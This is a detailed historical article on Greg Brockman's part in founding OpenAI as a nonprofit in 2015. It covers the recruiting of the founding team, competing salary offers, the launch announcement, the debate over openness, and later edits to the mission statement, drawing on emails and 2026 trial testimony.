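# Greg Brockman's role in founding OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015

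## How did Brockman come to the dinner where OpenAI was first discussed?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit artificial intelligence research laboratory, which its founders announced on 11 December 2015. A nonprofit has no owners to receive profits, and it must use its money and assets for its stated purpose. The founders' long-term goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across a very broad range of tasks. In the announcement post, *Introducing OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever listed Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and reported that donors had committed $1 billion.

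Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of Stripe, an online payments company, until that May. Ilya Sutskever was a machine learning researcher at Google. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that invests small sums in very young startups in return for a share of each, and coaches their founders. Musk headed the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla, and had been warning the public that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Metz recounted in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

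Altman and Musk had been emailing about starting a laboratory since May 2015, and by late June they had agreed on an outline. The story of OpenAI usually starts later that summer, with a dinner at the Rosewood, a hotel in Menlo Park, California, where these four and several others discussed the idea. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and through OpenAI's replies to it. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Brockman's side of the story has fewer records from the time and relies much more on recollections, some of them from after the lawsuit began.

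### Google's lead

The excitement of those years came from deep learning, a method in which programmers train a many-layered network of simple computing units on large amounts of data instead of writing rules. In 2012 AlexNet, a network that Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, beat its rivals by a wide margin in the main contest for recognising objects in photographs. Other researchers soon got good results with similar networks in speech and translation.

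Google hired Sutskever and his two colleagues in 2013. In January 2014 it acquired DeepMind, a London company whose founders, including Demis Hassabis, had set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Anyone who took AGI seriously in 2015 could see that Google employed a large share of the people likely to build it.

According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page had agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member. The council met once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was "basically bullshit". He began hosting his own dinners on AI safety and sought a private meeting with President Obama. In one argument, Page called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Musk later testified that the argument helped motivate the founding of OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

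Musk was suing OpenAI when he gave that testimony, but a document from before the lawsuit is consistent with it. In February 2016, answering a question from Brockman about salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news".

### What Altman and Musk had already agreed

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC might start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought they could recruit many of the top fifty or so people. The technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would get pay like that of a successful startup if the project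 worked. The project would comply with all regulation and actively support it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the message.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, that it would be better for Altman's group to build AI than for Google to. This doesn't follow from the claim that somebody will build it, and the email contains no argument for it. Musk probably needed none, given Page and the safety council. He replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation."

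A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent a fuller plan. It became Exhibit 5 at the trial, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes it as having five parts:

- **Mission.** The laboratory would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Altman called this the "distributed" version of the future, the one that seemed safest to him. Safety would be a "first-class requirement".
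- **Team.** It would start with seven to ten people, in a spare YC building in Mountain View, and grow from there.
- **Governance.** Five people would oversee it: Altman, Musk, the Microsoft founder Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world".
- **Musk's part.** Altman hoped Musk would come by about once a month to talk to the researchers, or at least support the project in public, which would help with hiring.
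- **A letter on regulation.** Altman would hold back a planned public letter until the laboratory was under way, and Musk need not sign it.

The governance part was the most detailed. The five overseers would decide what the good of the world required when it was not obvious. The researchers would receive a competitive salary and shares in YC's startups, so that their chance of getting rich would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. What to publish as open source would remain under discussion.

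The mission was to spread the power of AI among individuals, but the plan left the hardest decisions about it to five very wealthy men, including the two writing the emails. Musk's whole reply in June, sent the same night, was "Agree on all".

Neither of Altman's emails mentions Brockman. In the June plan, though, the group would at some point find someone to run the team. Altman thought that person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board", so they would do the work without having the final say.

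### From Turing to Stripe

Brockman grew up in North Dakota and took a year off after high school, when he wrote a hundred pages of a chemistry textbook. A friend told him no publisher would take it from someone without a doctorate. He decided to put the material on a website and taught himself to program to build it. He told this story in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

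Around the same time he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper is famous for its test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. Brockman was more struck by Turing's ideas about how to build such a machine. Turing doubted that programmers could write down all the rules, so he suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. This idea was strange and attractive to a new programmer. Programmers normally have to understand a problem before they can write code to solve it, but a machine that learned might solve problems nobody understood.

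He tried it himself, and got as far as a chatbot that could talk convincingly about the weather. At Harvard he asked professors about doing AI research, and they showed him the language software of the day, which relied on hand-written grammatical rules. He concluded it would never lead to what Turing had described. He moved on to other kinds of programming, transferred to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and dropped out in 2010 to join the brothers Patrick and John Collison at the startup that became Stripe.

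In *#define CTO*, a post he wrote while at Stripe, Brockman described building the company's servers and its vault for credit card numbers, but also running the recruiting programme, writing guides to the company's culture and making its first T-shirts. He called the role full-time "early employee". When Stripe hired a manager to take over most of this work, Brockman asked roughly twenty technology chiefs at other companies what they did all day. He had expected them to be chief architects, but only one was. He went back to writing code, and admitted that he had not yet fully defined his role.

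Brockman kept seeing headlines of the form "deep learning for X" on Hacker News, a news site for programmers, and had no idea what the phrase meant. As he told Stratechery, he knew one person in the field and asked for introductions to others, and the introductions kept leading back to his smartest friends from college, which he took as a strong signal. He also started a weekly reading group at Stripe on AI safety and AI's long-term future. The available material was mostly philosophy and thought experiments found online. He recalled deciding that he could do nothing more worthwhile with his career than "help AI go slightly better".

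Brockman does not mention rivalry with Google, the first reason in Altman's email, in this account. He gave it as president of OpenAI, eleven years later and a few months after a trial over his motives, and it makes the path from Turing to OpenAI look rather straight. He had already told the Turing part in *My path to OpenAI*, a post from the company's early years, but his blog from 2015 suggests that the rest was less settled. *Leaving Stripe*, his farewell post, opens with his long-standing wish to build a startup. In another post, he wrote that he had always wanted to attend the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, if he ever had three months free, and that now he did. He also joined the board of Stellar, a nonprofit digital-currency project that he had been advising for about a year. Stellar gave its software away, so he was already familiar with running a technology project as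 a nonprofit before Altman's.

### The talk with Altman

By the spring of 2015 Brockman thought Stripe would succeed with or without him. Staying meant becoming a full-time manager, and he preferred to start something. As he was about to leave, Patrick Collison suggested that he talk to Altman, who had seen many young people in the same position and might have advice. Collison had introduced the two a couple of years before. According to Brockman, Collison was "kind of hoping" that Altman would persuade him to stay.

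Altman saw within about three minutes that Brockman would not. He asked what Brockman planned to do next, Brockman said he was thinking about something in AI, and Altman said that he was too. Brockman gave nearly the same account under oath in May 2026 (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He said the two "kept in touch" after this conversation.

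Brockman left Stripe in May. If he spoke to Altman shortly before leaving, they may well have talked before Altman emailed Musk on May 25, and Brockman could then claim to have been in the conversation almost from the start. But by Brockman's own account, Altman already had the idea, and there is no sign that Brockman helped write the proposal sent to Musk, which included a foundation and five overseers.

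### The dinner at the Rosewood

Altman said he organised the dinner to discuss what such an organisation might look like. It was in a private room at the Rosewood hotel on Sand Hill Road. In his post *#define CTO OpenAI*, Brockman listed those present as Musk, Altman, Sutskever, himself "and a handful of others". Several of the others were AI researchers. Brockman testified that Musk arrived an hour late.

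Brockman wrote that the guests had each brought their own ideas, but Musk and Altman already had a "crisp vision" of a project that would make AI safe and exist for everyone's good. The two had already discussed the plan in the June emails. At the dinner they could try it out on the people who would have to carry it out, and Brockman was hearing much of it for the first time.

The group at the dinner discussed whether it was too late to start a new laboratory. DeepMind had Google's money and computers, and a head start of several years in hiring. Brockman recalled the discussion in a later podcast interview, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*. According to Summify's machine-generated summary of the interview, the group could find no definitive reason why a new laboratory was impossible. This was weak evidence that one would succeed, especially since the group wanted to start one, but it was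 enough for them to keep considering the idea. Nothing more seems to have come out of the dinner itself.

The exact date of the dinner is uncertain. Many accounts say July 2015, while Brockman's post says August. His post is the best first-hand evidence of the date because he wrote it around the start of 2017, well before the lawsuit gave anyone a reason to dispute the chronology. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) placed the dinner "a few weeks" after Musk and Page stopped speaking, which happened soon after a party that summer. That fits August well but does not rule out late July. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains no emails between 24 June and 20 November that could settle the question. August is slightly more likely, but the dinner can safely be dated only to summer 2015.

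Altman drove Brockman home to San Francisco, about thirty miles away. In *Greg*, a later blog post about Brockman, Altman recalled that Brockman asked questions for the first half of the drive, "then declared he was in", and spent the second half planning logistics. The post is a tribute that opens by naming Brockman as the ideal cofounder, so Altman probably polished the story somewhat. Brockman confirmed the ride home in his testimony. In his own post, he described the decision less dramatically, writing that he wanted to contribute however he could and that he and Altman started rallying a team.

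It was also easier for Brockman to say yes than for the others, because he had been out of work since May. Altman and Musk were, as Altman put it, "both busy with day jobs", and Sutskever would have had to leave his job at Google.

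## How did Brockman assemble the founding team?

Brockman had the time to build a laboratory, but he had never worked in machine learning. He later wrote that for OpenAI's first three years he dreamed of becoming an expert in it "but made little progress". He did know how to recruit, because he had run much of Stripe's hiring. He and Altman agreed that they lacked "an AI technical visionary", someone whose intuition and ideas the others could rely on. Sutskever was the obvious person, but he did not finally commit until the day of the announcement.

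### Finding candidates

Brockman already had some leads from introductions he had asked for while still at Stripe. According to Altman, Brockman then researched each candidate's background, planned every detail of the interviews, kept sending thoughtful follow-ups and answered email in about five minutes.

One of the candidates was Wojciech Zaremba, a Polish researcher who was finishing a doctorate in deep learning at New York University and had interned at Nvidia, Google and Facebook. He joined the founding team despite oversleeping for his first meeting with Brockman, which he recalled on a 2021 podcast described in *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024).

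Altman coached Brockman on the pitch. He once told Brockman that the vision he described wasn't bold enough, and by Altman's account Brockman had fixed this by the next time he gave the talk. The pitch mattered a lot because the laboratory had no results, no settled name and, for most of the autumn, no formal offers to make.

### Napa

Brockman also faced what he calls the "symmetry problem". Good researchers want to work with other good researchers, so each candidate was more likely to join if the others did, and nobody wanted to commit first. Someone who left Google too early might end up in a lab of three people. The project could have stalled even if every candidate liked the idea.

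Brockman invited the researchers he had identified to an offsite in Napa, north of San Francisco, before there were any official offers, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, Summify's machine-generated summary of his April 2026 podcast interview. Zaremba met Altman and Sutskever there, along with John Schulman, who worked on reinforcement learning, and Andrej Karpathy, who worked on computer vision. They talked about AGI. The meeting took place in autumn 2015 and must have been before 22 November, because Brockman was sending out offer letters by then.

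Nobody who went to Napa had to join, but each of them could see who else was interested and find out whether they liked one another. At the trial, Brockman said that the group once sat in traffic for an hour and a half before the launch and didn't notice because they were having such a good time. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, found the "gee-whiz energy" of this testimony a bit much. Brockman was a defendant and the story flatters him, but people who enjoy each other's company that much are easier to recruit together.

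According to Brockman, the group also came out of Napa with a technical plan:

1. **Solve reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, such as a higher score in a game.
2. **Solve unsupervised learning.** In unsupervised learning, a program finds patterns in data that nobody has labelled, for example by predicting the next word in a text.
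3. **Gradually learn more complicated things.**

Farnam Street, which produced the podcast, calls this the plan OpenAI "has followed for a decade". Brockman made that claim himself in 2026, knowing how the decade had gone. It is partly right. OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2 learned by reinforcement, and its GPT language models got most of their ability from unlabelled text. But the first two steps were well-known open problems and the third rules out almost nothing, so the plan would have fitted many other histories of OpenAI about as well.

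Sutskever's February 2016 email to Musk better shows what the team believed at the time. He listed unsupervised learning, transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to do another) and lifetime learning among the problems still to solve. He also wrote that massive computer clusters were worth having but that they "play a less important role" than ideas. Brockman now says the Dota project taught OpenAI how far simple methods could go with enormous computing power. If so, the Napa plan included good problems but not yet the approach that worked best on them.

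Sutskever's view explains why the founders put so much effort into hiring. "Powerful ideas are produced by top people," he wrote in the same email. If he was right, a laboratory with far fewer computers than Google still had a chance, provided it hired the right people.

### Offers and counter-offers

On 22 November Brockman sent Musk the template for the offer letters. Each person would receive a salary of $175,000 and, in return for advising YC, 0.25% of every batch of YC startups that they were present for. The offer also included health insurance, paid parental leave, help with visas, and unlimited vacation with a recommendation to take four weeks. Brockman's covering note asked candidates to forgive "any bumpiness along the way", since these were the group's first official offers.

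Musk approved the template but wanted a cash bonus to be the default, with an option to convert it into YC stock or possibly SpaceX stock. He had told Altman two days earlier that paying people partly in YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives".

Competitors could pay much more. Brockman collected some figures for Musk in February 2016, when he was making the first full-time offers after the launch. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes his list:

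| Researcher | Rival | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind | Offer of $250,000 a year in total, which he thought he could easily raise to $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | Verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | Already earning $800,000 a year, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | Already earning $165,000 a year plus $600,000 in stock |

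The pay gap varied widely from person to person. Zaremba gave up about seven times his OpenAI salary, assuming Facebook would have put its offer in writing. Schulman gave up much less, and after OpenAI raised its salaries in December, he was earning more than DeepMind had offered him.

A threat from DeepMind prompted that raise. On the morning of the 11 December launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project. He said DeepMind was already "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main annual conference, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, the founding team's salaries rose by $100,000, to $275,000. OpenAI also asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counter-offers. This was the symmetry problem in reverse, because one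 departure could have made the others reconsider.

The YC stock was harder to price. Brockman treated a $125,000 annual bonus as equal to 0.12% in YC stock. Staff could not sell the stock for eight years, so he discounted its future value by 20% a year. At that rate, $125,000 today corresponds to $125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸, or about $750,000, after eight years. Brockman said this number "sounds a lot more impressive". By the same method, the founding team's 0.25% would be worth about $260,000 today and about $1.55 million after eight years. Even on these assumptions, Zaremba would have done better at Facebook, and he wouldn't have had to wait for YC's startups to succeed.

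So OpenAI mostly had to compete on its mission and on the other people who were joining. Altman reported on launch day that the team was saying things like "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He was reassuring a donor, which gave him a reason to make the team sound confident, but money does not easily explain Zaremba's choice to join.

The announcement named nine founding members, including Brockman, Sutskever, Schulman, Zaremba and Karpathy. According to Summify, one potential early member went to Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, instead of OpenAI. Tulloch and Goodfellow were not on the list either, and Brockman was still trying to recruit both in February. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the large pay cut. Goodfellow said money was not his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in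 the Bay Area.

Brockman ran the recruiting but looked to Musk to decide how much to spend. He asked Musk whether to hold firm on Tulloch's pay and how much to offer Goodfellow, admitting that he did not "yet feel comfortable making decisions here" on his own. Musk replied, "Let's go higher."

### Who recruited Sutskever?

At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that he had thought of the idea and the name, "recruited the key people" and taught them all he knew, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He said he had recruited Sutskever while Page and his Google co-founder Sergey Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. Musk said Page then "refused to speak to me ever again".

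Brockman, whom Musk was suing, gave a different account. He testified that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver", and that they discussed it several times. As the launch approached, Brockman pressed him for an answer, and Sutskever said yes in a last-minute text message. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported both men's testimony.

Both men had a reason to exaggerate their own part, so the emails from 2015 are more useful. On 20 November Altman was already planning to put Sutskever on the board. Two days later Brockman told Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were considering new names for the laboratory. Sutskever was helping to plan OpenAI three weeks before the launch, though he still hadn't firmly agreed to join.

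On the day of the launch, Musk asked Altman, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30, Altman replied, "yes committed committed. just gave his word." This closely fits Brockman's story of wavering and a late decision. Musk probably didn't secure the final yes, since he had to ask whether there was one. But Altman didn't say how Sutskever gave his word, or to whom, and the evidence for the text message to Brockman is Brockman's own testimony.

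Musk probably did help recruit Sutskever. In the same exchange he offered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain, and called the matter his "absolute top priority". He may have phoned Sutskever earlier in the autumn, which the emails would not necessarily show. Sutskever testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur early on (Fortune, 2026) and that Musk pushed him outside his comfort zone (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Sutskever would plausibly have been less willing to leave Google for a new laboratory without Musk's backing.

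Sutskever also worried about Musk. In early texts to Brockman, which Lopatto and Lawler quoted from the trial, he expected that Musk might spend half a day a week with them. He feared that the work environment "can become very stressful" and that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it". The texts seem to come from before the laboratory opened, because Sutskever was imagining what working there would be like. They show that he took his doubts to Brockman, though they don't prove that Brockman changed Sutskever's mind.

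Sutskever testified a decade later that he had declined $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. In a February 2016 email, Brockman worried that Google would offer Goodfellow "the numbers they threw at Ilya". The email doesn't confirm the exact figure, but it supports Sutskever's account that Google offered him a lot of money.

Other parts of Musk's testimony fit the record less well. Altman proposed a nonprofit AI laboratory to Musk in an email of 25 May 2015, which makes it hard to credit Musk alone with the idea. Musk's account of his break with Page is also hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's report that the two men had stopped speaking before the Rosewood dinner, months before Sutskever left Google. If that report is right, Sutskever's departure may have made the break permanent, but it can't have caused it.

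Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a November 2015 email in which Musk told Altman about a "great call with Greg" and said he was "super impressed with everyone so far". The email reads as if Musk was getting to know a team that others had put together. His money and reputation made OpenAI more attractive to Sutskever and probably to several other "key people", but Brockman, with Altman's help, seems to have done most of the recruiting.

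### The apartment and Altman's verdict

Brockman also did a lot of less visible work, as he had in his early years at Stripe. Altman credits him with defining the culture, making the offers, organising the offsites, ordering supplies and cleaning up after meals. The journalist Keach Hagey recounts in a podcast on Audioboom that when the laboratory started work in January 2016, its office was Brockman's apartment in San Francisco.

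The announcement was also partly meant to attract recruits. When Brockman sent Musk a draft on 22 November, he said it was most important to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wanted it to appeal more to the general public. On 8 December Musk complained to Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, which was close to what Brockman had told him in November, and added, "Not sure Greg totally gets that."

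Altman suggested that Brockman lead the organisation with Sutskever, and praised him for being open to the unusual arrangement. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified at the trial that the two were the "main leaders" in the early days. In *Achiam talked about the roles of Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever* (2026), he calls Sutskever a "scientific visionary" and Brockman the "engineering workhorse" who pushed to build large systems.

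Altman went further in his post, writing that "OpenAI wouldn't have happened without Greg." He was describing a friend and co-founder in a post meant to show what an ideal cofounder looks like, so we should expect some generosity, but many of the details hold up. The emails show Brockman sending the offers, tracking what rivals paid and pursuing candidates after the launch, which was full-time work that neither Altman nor Musk was going to do.

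Brockman may not have been the only person who could have assembled the team. Altman had been planning since June to find someone to run it, and with Musk's money and his own contacts he might well have found another capable organiser. The need for speed better supports Altman's view that nobody else could have done it. DeepMind was ready to bid for the whole team the day after the launch, and Sutskever committed only 75 minutes before the announcement was due. With a less persistent recruiter, Altman and Musk would probably still have started a laboratory, but perhaps without Sutskever.

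## What did the December 2015 announcement promise, and why a nonprofit?

Brockman and Sutskever published the roughly 600-word announcement on the afternoon of 11 December, a little over an hour after Sutskever finally committed. Conn (2015) reprinted the full text that day in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

Brockman signed the announcement, but several people worked on its opening. He had an early draft by 22 November. On 8 December Musk sent Altman a new version of the first paragraphs, explaining that they would be "what everyone reads and what the press mostly quotes". Altman replied about an hour later with his own version. Much of the published opening is already in Musk's version, including the aim of benefiting "humanity as a whole" and the phrase "in the spirit of liberty", though Musk may have taken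 some of this from Brockman's draft. Musk's and Altman's versions both warned readers that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. The published text describes the work as "difficult" but doesn't mention pay.

Brockman and Sutskever justified the nonprofit form in one sentence, writing that because their research was "free from financial obligations", they could "better focus on a positive human impact". Unlike a company with shareholders, a nonprofit laboratory doesn't have to consider whether its research will make money. But it still needs money for researchers and computers, and it has to ask donors for whatever it doesn't earn. The argument therefore works only while donors are generous or research is cheap, and in 2015 the founders expected both.

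Brockman and Sutskever also explained in the announcement why the world needed such a laboratory. They wrote that AI had surprised people so often that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that it might do enormous good or enormous damage. When it did come within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They hoped OpenAI would grow into one.

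Being a nonprofit reduces self-interest because there are no shareholders to please. It does much less to keep a laboratory in the lead, and it could hurt if staying there proved very expensive. The announcement contains nothing about what OpenAI would do in that case.

### Firm promises and soft ones

Few of the statements in the announcement are firm:

- **Nonprofit status.** OpenAI "is a non-profit", and its aim as one is to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders".
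- **Patents.** These "will be shared with the world", if there are any.
- **Collaboration.** OpenAI will "freely collaborate" with people at other institutions.
- **Publication.** Researchers will be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts or code. Nobody has to.
- **Work with companies.** OpenAI "expect[s]" to research and deploy new technologies with them.

Even the firm statements leave some room. A laboratory can keep an invention to itself by not patenting it. The statement about nonprofit status is in the present tense and doesn't pledge that the status would last. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had ever promised the company would remain a nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. They have a point about the announcement's wording, but the founders also wrote that they believed "the goal and the structure are right", and a researcher deciding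 whether to turn down Google is unlikely to have thought the structure was temporary.

Some readers took the soft promises for firm ones. Higginbotham (2015) reported in Fortune on launch day that OpenAI would make any advances public. The blogger Patrick Durusau, who copied out the full text that night in *Introducing OpenAI* (Durusau, 2015), thought the name suited the project's "planned transparency". The name probably did more than the text to create this impression.

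### Was openness safe?

In interviews at the launch, Musk and Altman went further than the announcement, arguing that spreading AI widely would itself make the world safer. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) quotes Musk calling wide access "the best defense against the misuse of AI". Altman reasoned that most people are good, so many AIs together could contain the occasional bad actor.

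Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) raised an objection within a week. The objection depends on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to respond. Suppose this happens and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI has published everything, someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware can skip the safety work and build the unsafe one. Altman's many good AIs would not help, because the first AI to take off would already be too far ahead of them.

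On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the published emails, sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised the objection fairly and didn't dispute it. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup."

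This answers the objection only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close, but the announcement Sutskever had signed three weeks earlier based its argument on how hard that is to predict.

Brockman gave his own view in March 2016, when a Wired fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a draft answer that he ran past Musk, he wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He also wrote that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Brockman was ready to see this reservation in print, so it was not a secret among the founders, though his draft left out the part about recruitment.

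That September, OpenAI applied for tax exemption as a charity. It told the tax authorities that it would regularly release its results and share its software under open-source licences, but that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. This fits Sutskever's plan to share for now, though an outsider would have learned very little from it about the plan to stop sharing.

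Sutskever's email stayed private until March 2024, when OpenAI published it in reply to Musk's lawsuit as evidence that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (OpenAI, 2024). It is good evidence of what Musk accepted in January 2016, but weaker evidence of what donors and recruits understood the month before.

### One sentence in two versions

One sentence about openness in the announcement exists in two versions. In Conn's reprint, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The same wording appears in Durusau's copy, made at 11:55 that night, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, from the next day. The page now on the company's website has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without "safely" (OpenAI, 2015).

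The word "safely" matters to the argument about openness because it makes safety a limit on how widely anyone should distribute AI. The version of the announcement without it contains no form of the word "safe".

Evidence from December 2015 suggests that OpenAI cut the word "safely" that month, rather than years later as it became more commercial. The Kurzweil Library's article, dated 11 December, already has "as possible" without it, and so does Slate Star Codex on 17 December. Future Timeline (2015) still had "safely" on 16 December, though it may have copied an earlier article. The shorter wording could be a misquotation, since the Kurzweil Library joined two separate passages in reverse order and Slate Star Codex changed "advance" to "advancing". But it would be odd for two writers to shorten the same phrase in the same way by accident.

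OpenAI most likely edited the sentence within about a week of the launch. But two versions may have gone out on launch day, since Musk's and Altman's drafts of 8 December both had "as broadly as possible" and neither mentioned safety. The surviving copies are not enough to date the change, and there is no evidence of who made it or why. OpenAI has also updated its Twitter handle on the page and removed an email address, so at least some of its edits were routine.

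### From "digital intelligence" to AGI

Brockman and Sutskever didn't use the term "AGI" in the announcement, but they described the idea. They wrote about "digital intelligence", "human-level AI", and systems that might one day match people on "virtually every intellectual task". They didn't say OpenAI would build such a system, although Altman's plan in June had been to create the first one.

The now-familiar mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, came later. An undated "About" page from OpenAI describes the mission as building "safe AGI" and spreading its benefits widely. The page probably dates from the second half of 2017, because it mentions a full-time staff of 60, and Sutskever put the headcount at 55 that July and wanted 80 by January. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".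 It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also warns publicly that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing, much as Sutskever had predicted in his email.

Brockman and Sutskever repeated the mission in *The OpenAI Mission* in March 2019, on the day they announced OpenAI LP, a company that could pay investors a limited return.

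The tax filings changed more slowly. American charities must describe their mission every year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording from 2016 to 2024:

| Filing for | Change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version, with the announcement's goal almost word for word, plus a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
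| 2018 | Drops the wish to share openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence", and OpenAI will now build safe AI itself instead of helping the world to |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and nothing else |

The last change to OpenAI's mission statement removed both "safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connected the loss of "safely" with the company's restructuring. Ebrahim called the changes an explicit signal that profits now came before safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*).

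That reads too much into the word "safely," which had been in that position only since 2022. The new sentence comes from the Charter, which was more than seven years old when OpenAI submitted the filing in late 2025. The words about financial return matter more, because they had been in the announcement and in every filing since 2016, and they were the closest thing in the mission to a reason for being a nonprofit.

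### Who chose the nonprofit form?

Altman proposed making OpenAI a nonprofit. He suggested "some sort of nonprofit" in his first email to Musk in May 2015. When Stratechery asked Brockman in 2026 whether he had been on board with it, he said that being a nonprofit "is something that Sam had proposed". He thought that starting that way "made perfect sense" because the technology was bigger than any traditional structure, and he added that no existing corporate structure fully captured the mission. By then OpenAI had changed its structure twice and Brockman had spent days in court over it, so he had good reasons to describe the nonprofit as someone else's idea and as one sensible option among several. But the 2015 emails support his account of whose idea it was.

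On 20 November 2015 Altman sent Musk the plan for what he then called YC AI. It would be a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board, two outsiders would join later, and Brockman would have no seat. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

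Musk replied the same day that the laboratory should be independent of YC and that the structure didn't "seem optimal". He thought it would "probably" be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company that can have shareholders and pay them profits. He also objected to paying staff partly in YC stock, which had been Altman's idea since June. Musk seems to have wanted the staff's rewards to depend on the laboratory's own success.

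OpenAI (2024) published this exchange that December under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The title overstates his position in 2015. Musk gave his opinion in a few sentences and apparently let the matter drop. Eighteen days later, he wrote an opening for the announcement that first called OpenAI a nonprofit and then said its structure was right.

There is less evidence of what Brockman thought about the nonprofit form at the time. The best is his 22 November email to Musk, sent with the draft announcement. He hoped OpenAI would "enter the field as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and he thought this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. There is no reason to doubt that his hope was sincere. But neutrality also helped him recruit, because he was trying to hire people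 away from Google with much less money, and a nonprofit could claim to be neutral more easily than another company could.

### The certificate of incorporation

The legally binding promises are in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, not the announcement. Jonathan Levy signed the certificate and filed it in Delaware on 8 December, while Musk and Altman were exchanging opening paragraphs. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit submitted to California's charity regulator, includes a copy.

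Under the third article of its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI exists only for charitable or educational purposes and is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Its specific purpose is to fund the development and distribution of AI technology. The technology is meant to benefit the public, and OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

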